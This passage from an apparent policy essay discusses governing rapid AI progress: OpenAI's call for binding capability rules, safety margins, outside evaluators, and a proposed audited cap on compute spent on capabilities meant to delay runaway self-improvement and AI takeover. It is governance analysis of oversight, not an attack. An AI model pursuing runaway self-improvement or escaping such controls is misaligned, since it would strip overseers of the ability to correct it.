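Lehane asked Congress for mandatory rules based on capability and said the recent jump in capabilities had led OpenAI to support some state bills it had not endorsed before. Critics doubted the change, and the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's earlier efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits. Whatever OpenAI wants, binding thresholds would not make the evidence any clearer, though they would force companies to respond once it was clear.

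Safety margins deal with ambiguity by having developers act while they are still fairly sure that a model is safe. The margin has to cover at least the progress models make while the developer builds safeguards. If progress becomes seven times as fast and safeguards still take as long to build, the margin has to be seven times as wide. The developer would then have to apply safeguards to many models that turn out to be harmless, and its managers would be tempted to cut the margin.

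An outside body has no product to launch, so it has less reason than the developer to interpret a borderline result as safe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much research AI does, but this role does not include the power to stop a training run. Even a body with that power would need a rule for ambiguous cases. If developers had to show that a model was safe before proceeding, they would have to wait when the results were ambiguous, but this could also block harmless models for months.

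Only an agreement deals with the fear that rivals will carry on. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor check these disclosures, and limit the share they use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

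Agreements also carry risks. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, pointed out that a coordinated slowdown could conflict with competition law. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies keep discovering better training methods that a limit stops them from using, the unused discoveries will build up. Someone could steal them, or a company could break the agreement and use them to advance very quickly. They still favour a limit because it would give researchers time, and more time if the agreement also restricted work on new training methods. But research ideas would be much harder for auditors to monitor than large training runs.
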